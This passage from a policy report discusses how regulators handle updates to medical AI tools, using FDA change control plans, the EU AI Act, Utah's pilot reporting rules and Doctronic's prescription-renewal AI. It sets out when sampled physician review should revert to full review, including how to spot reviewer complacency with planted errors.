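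### Rules for planned changes

Medical regulators face a related problem when a manufacturer wants to improve a device they have already approved. Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

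Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

For the head CT tool, a plan might let the vendor retrain it on scans from a new machine, as long as it still misses no more than 7% of bleeds on a fixed test set. A plan that covered only retraining wouldn't allow the vendor to have the tool start alerting neurosurgeons directly.

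Such plans mainly concern the device, but an update can also change the user's work. Suppose a new version produces half as many false alarms and misses the same share of bleeds. It would pass the test, but radiologists who see fewer mistakes may start to check the tool less carefully. The vendor would need to test the new version with radiologists to find out whether they do.

### When to restore closer review

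A plan for reducing review should also state what would bring it back.

| Trigger | Why the old record no longer suffices | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The record belongs to the previous model | Repeat the tests and review every case for a set period |
| A changed use | The record doesn't cover the new tasks or patients | Start the new use in the first phase |
| A serious incident | A failure got past every check | Pause, then review every case until someone finds the cause |
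| Overseers catch fewer planted errors | The human check is weaker than it was | Reduce the workload, retrain or replace reviewers, and recheck recent cases |

Utah requires companies in its care pathway pilots to report a critical failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent work and restores physician review of every case.

This rule works only if somebody notices the incident, and people notice fewer incidents when they review fewer cases. If 12 harmful renewals occur in a year and physicians review a random 5% of all renewals, they have a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 12. Reviewing 10% raises that chance to 72%. Reported errors may therefore fall after a move to sampling only because physicians are reviewing fewer cases.

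A new model is easier to detect because the developer knows when it is coming. But Doctronic's agreement allows regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes to train the AI, while its three phases are based only on patient counts. An updated system could therefore be credited with an earlier version's record. A new underlying model should have to re-establish at least part of that record, though restarting phase 1 after every small fix would be excessive.

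Declining overseer performance is the hardest trigger to detect, especially when overseers lose skills gradually. If physicians' agreement with Doctronic's AI rose from 91% to 97%, the AI might have improved or the physicians might have stopped reading closely, and the monthly reports would show the same number either way. Planted errors could help tell which had happened, because attentive physicians would still reject them.

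Restoring full review also requires enough reviewers. If physicians sample 10% of 1,000 monthly renewals, they review 100, so returning to full review would take ten times as much of their time. A company that has let its reviewers go would have to suspend the service instead, and patients would have to find another way to get their medicine. Before a service moves to sampling, the regulator should ask who would do the other 900 reviews and how soon they could start.
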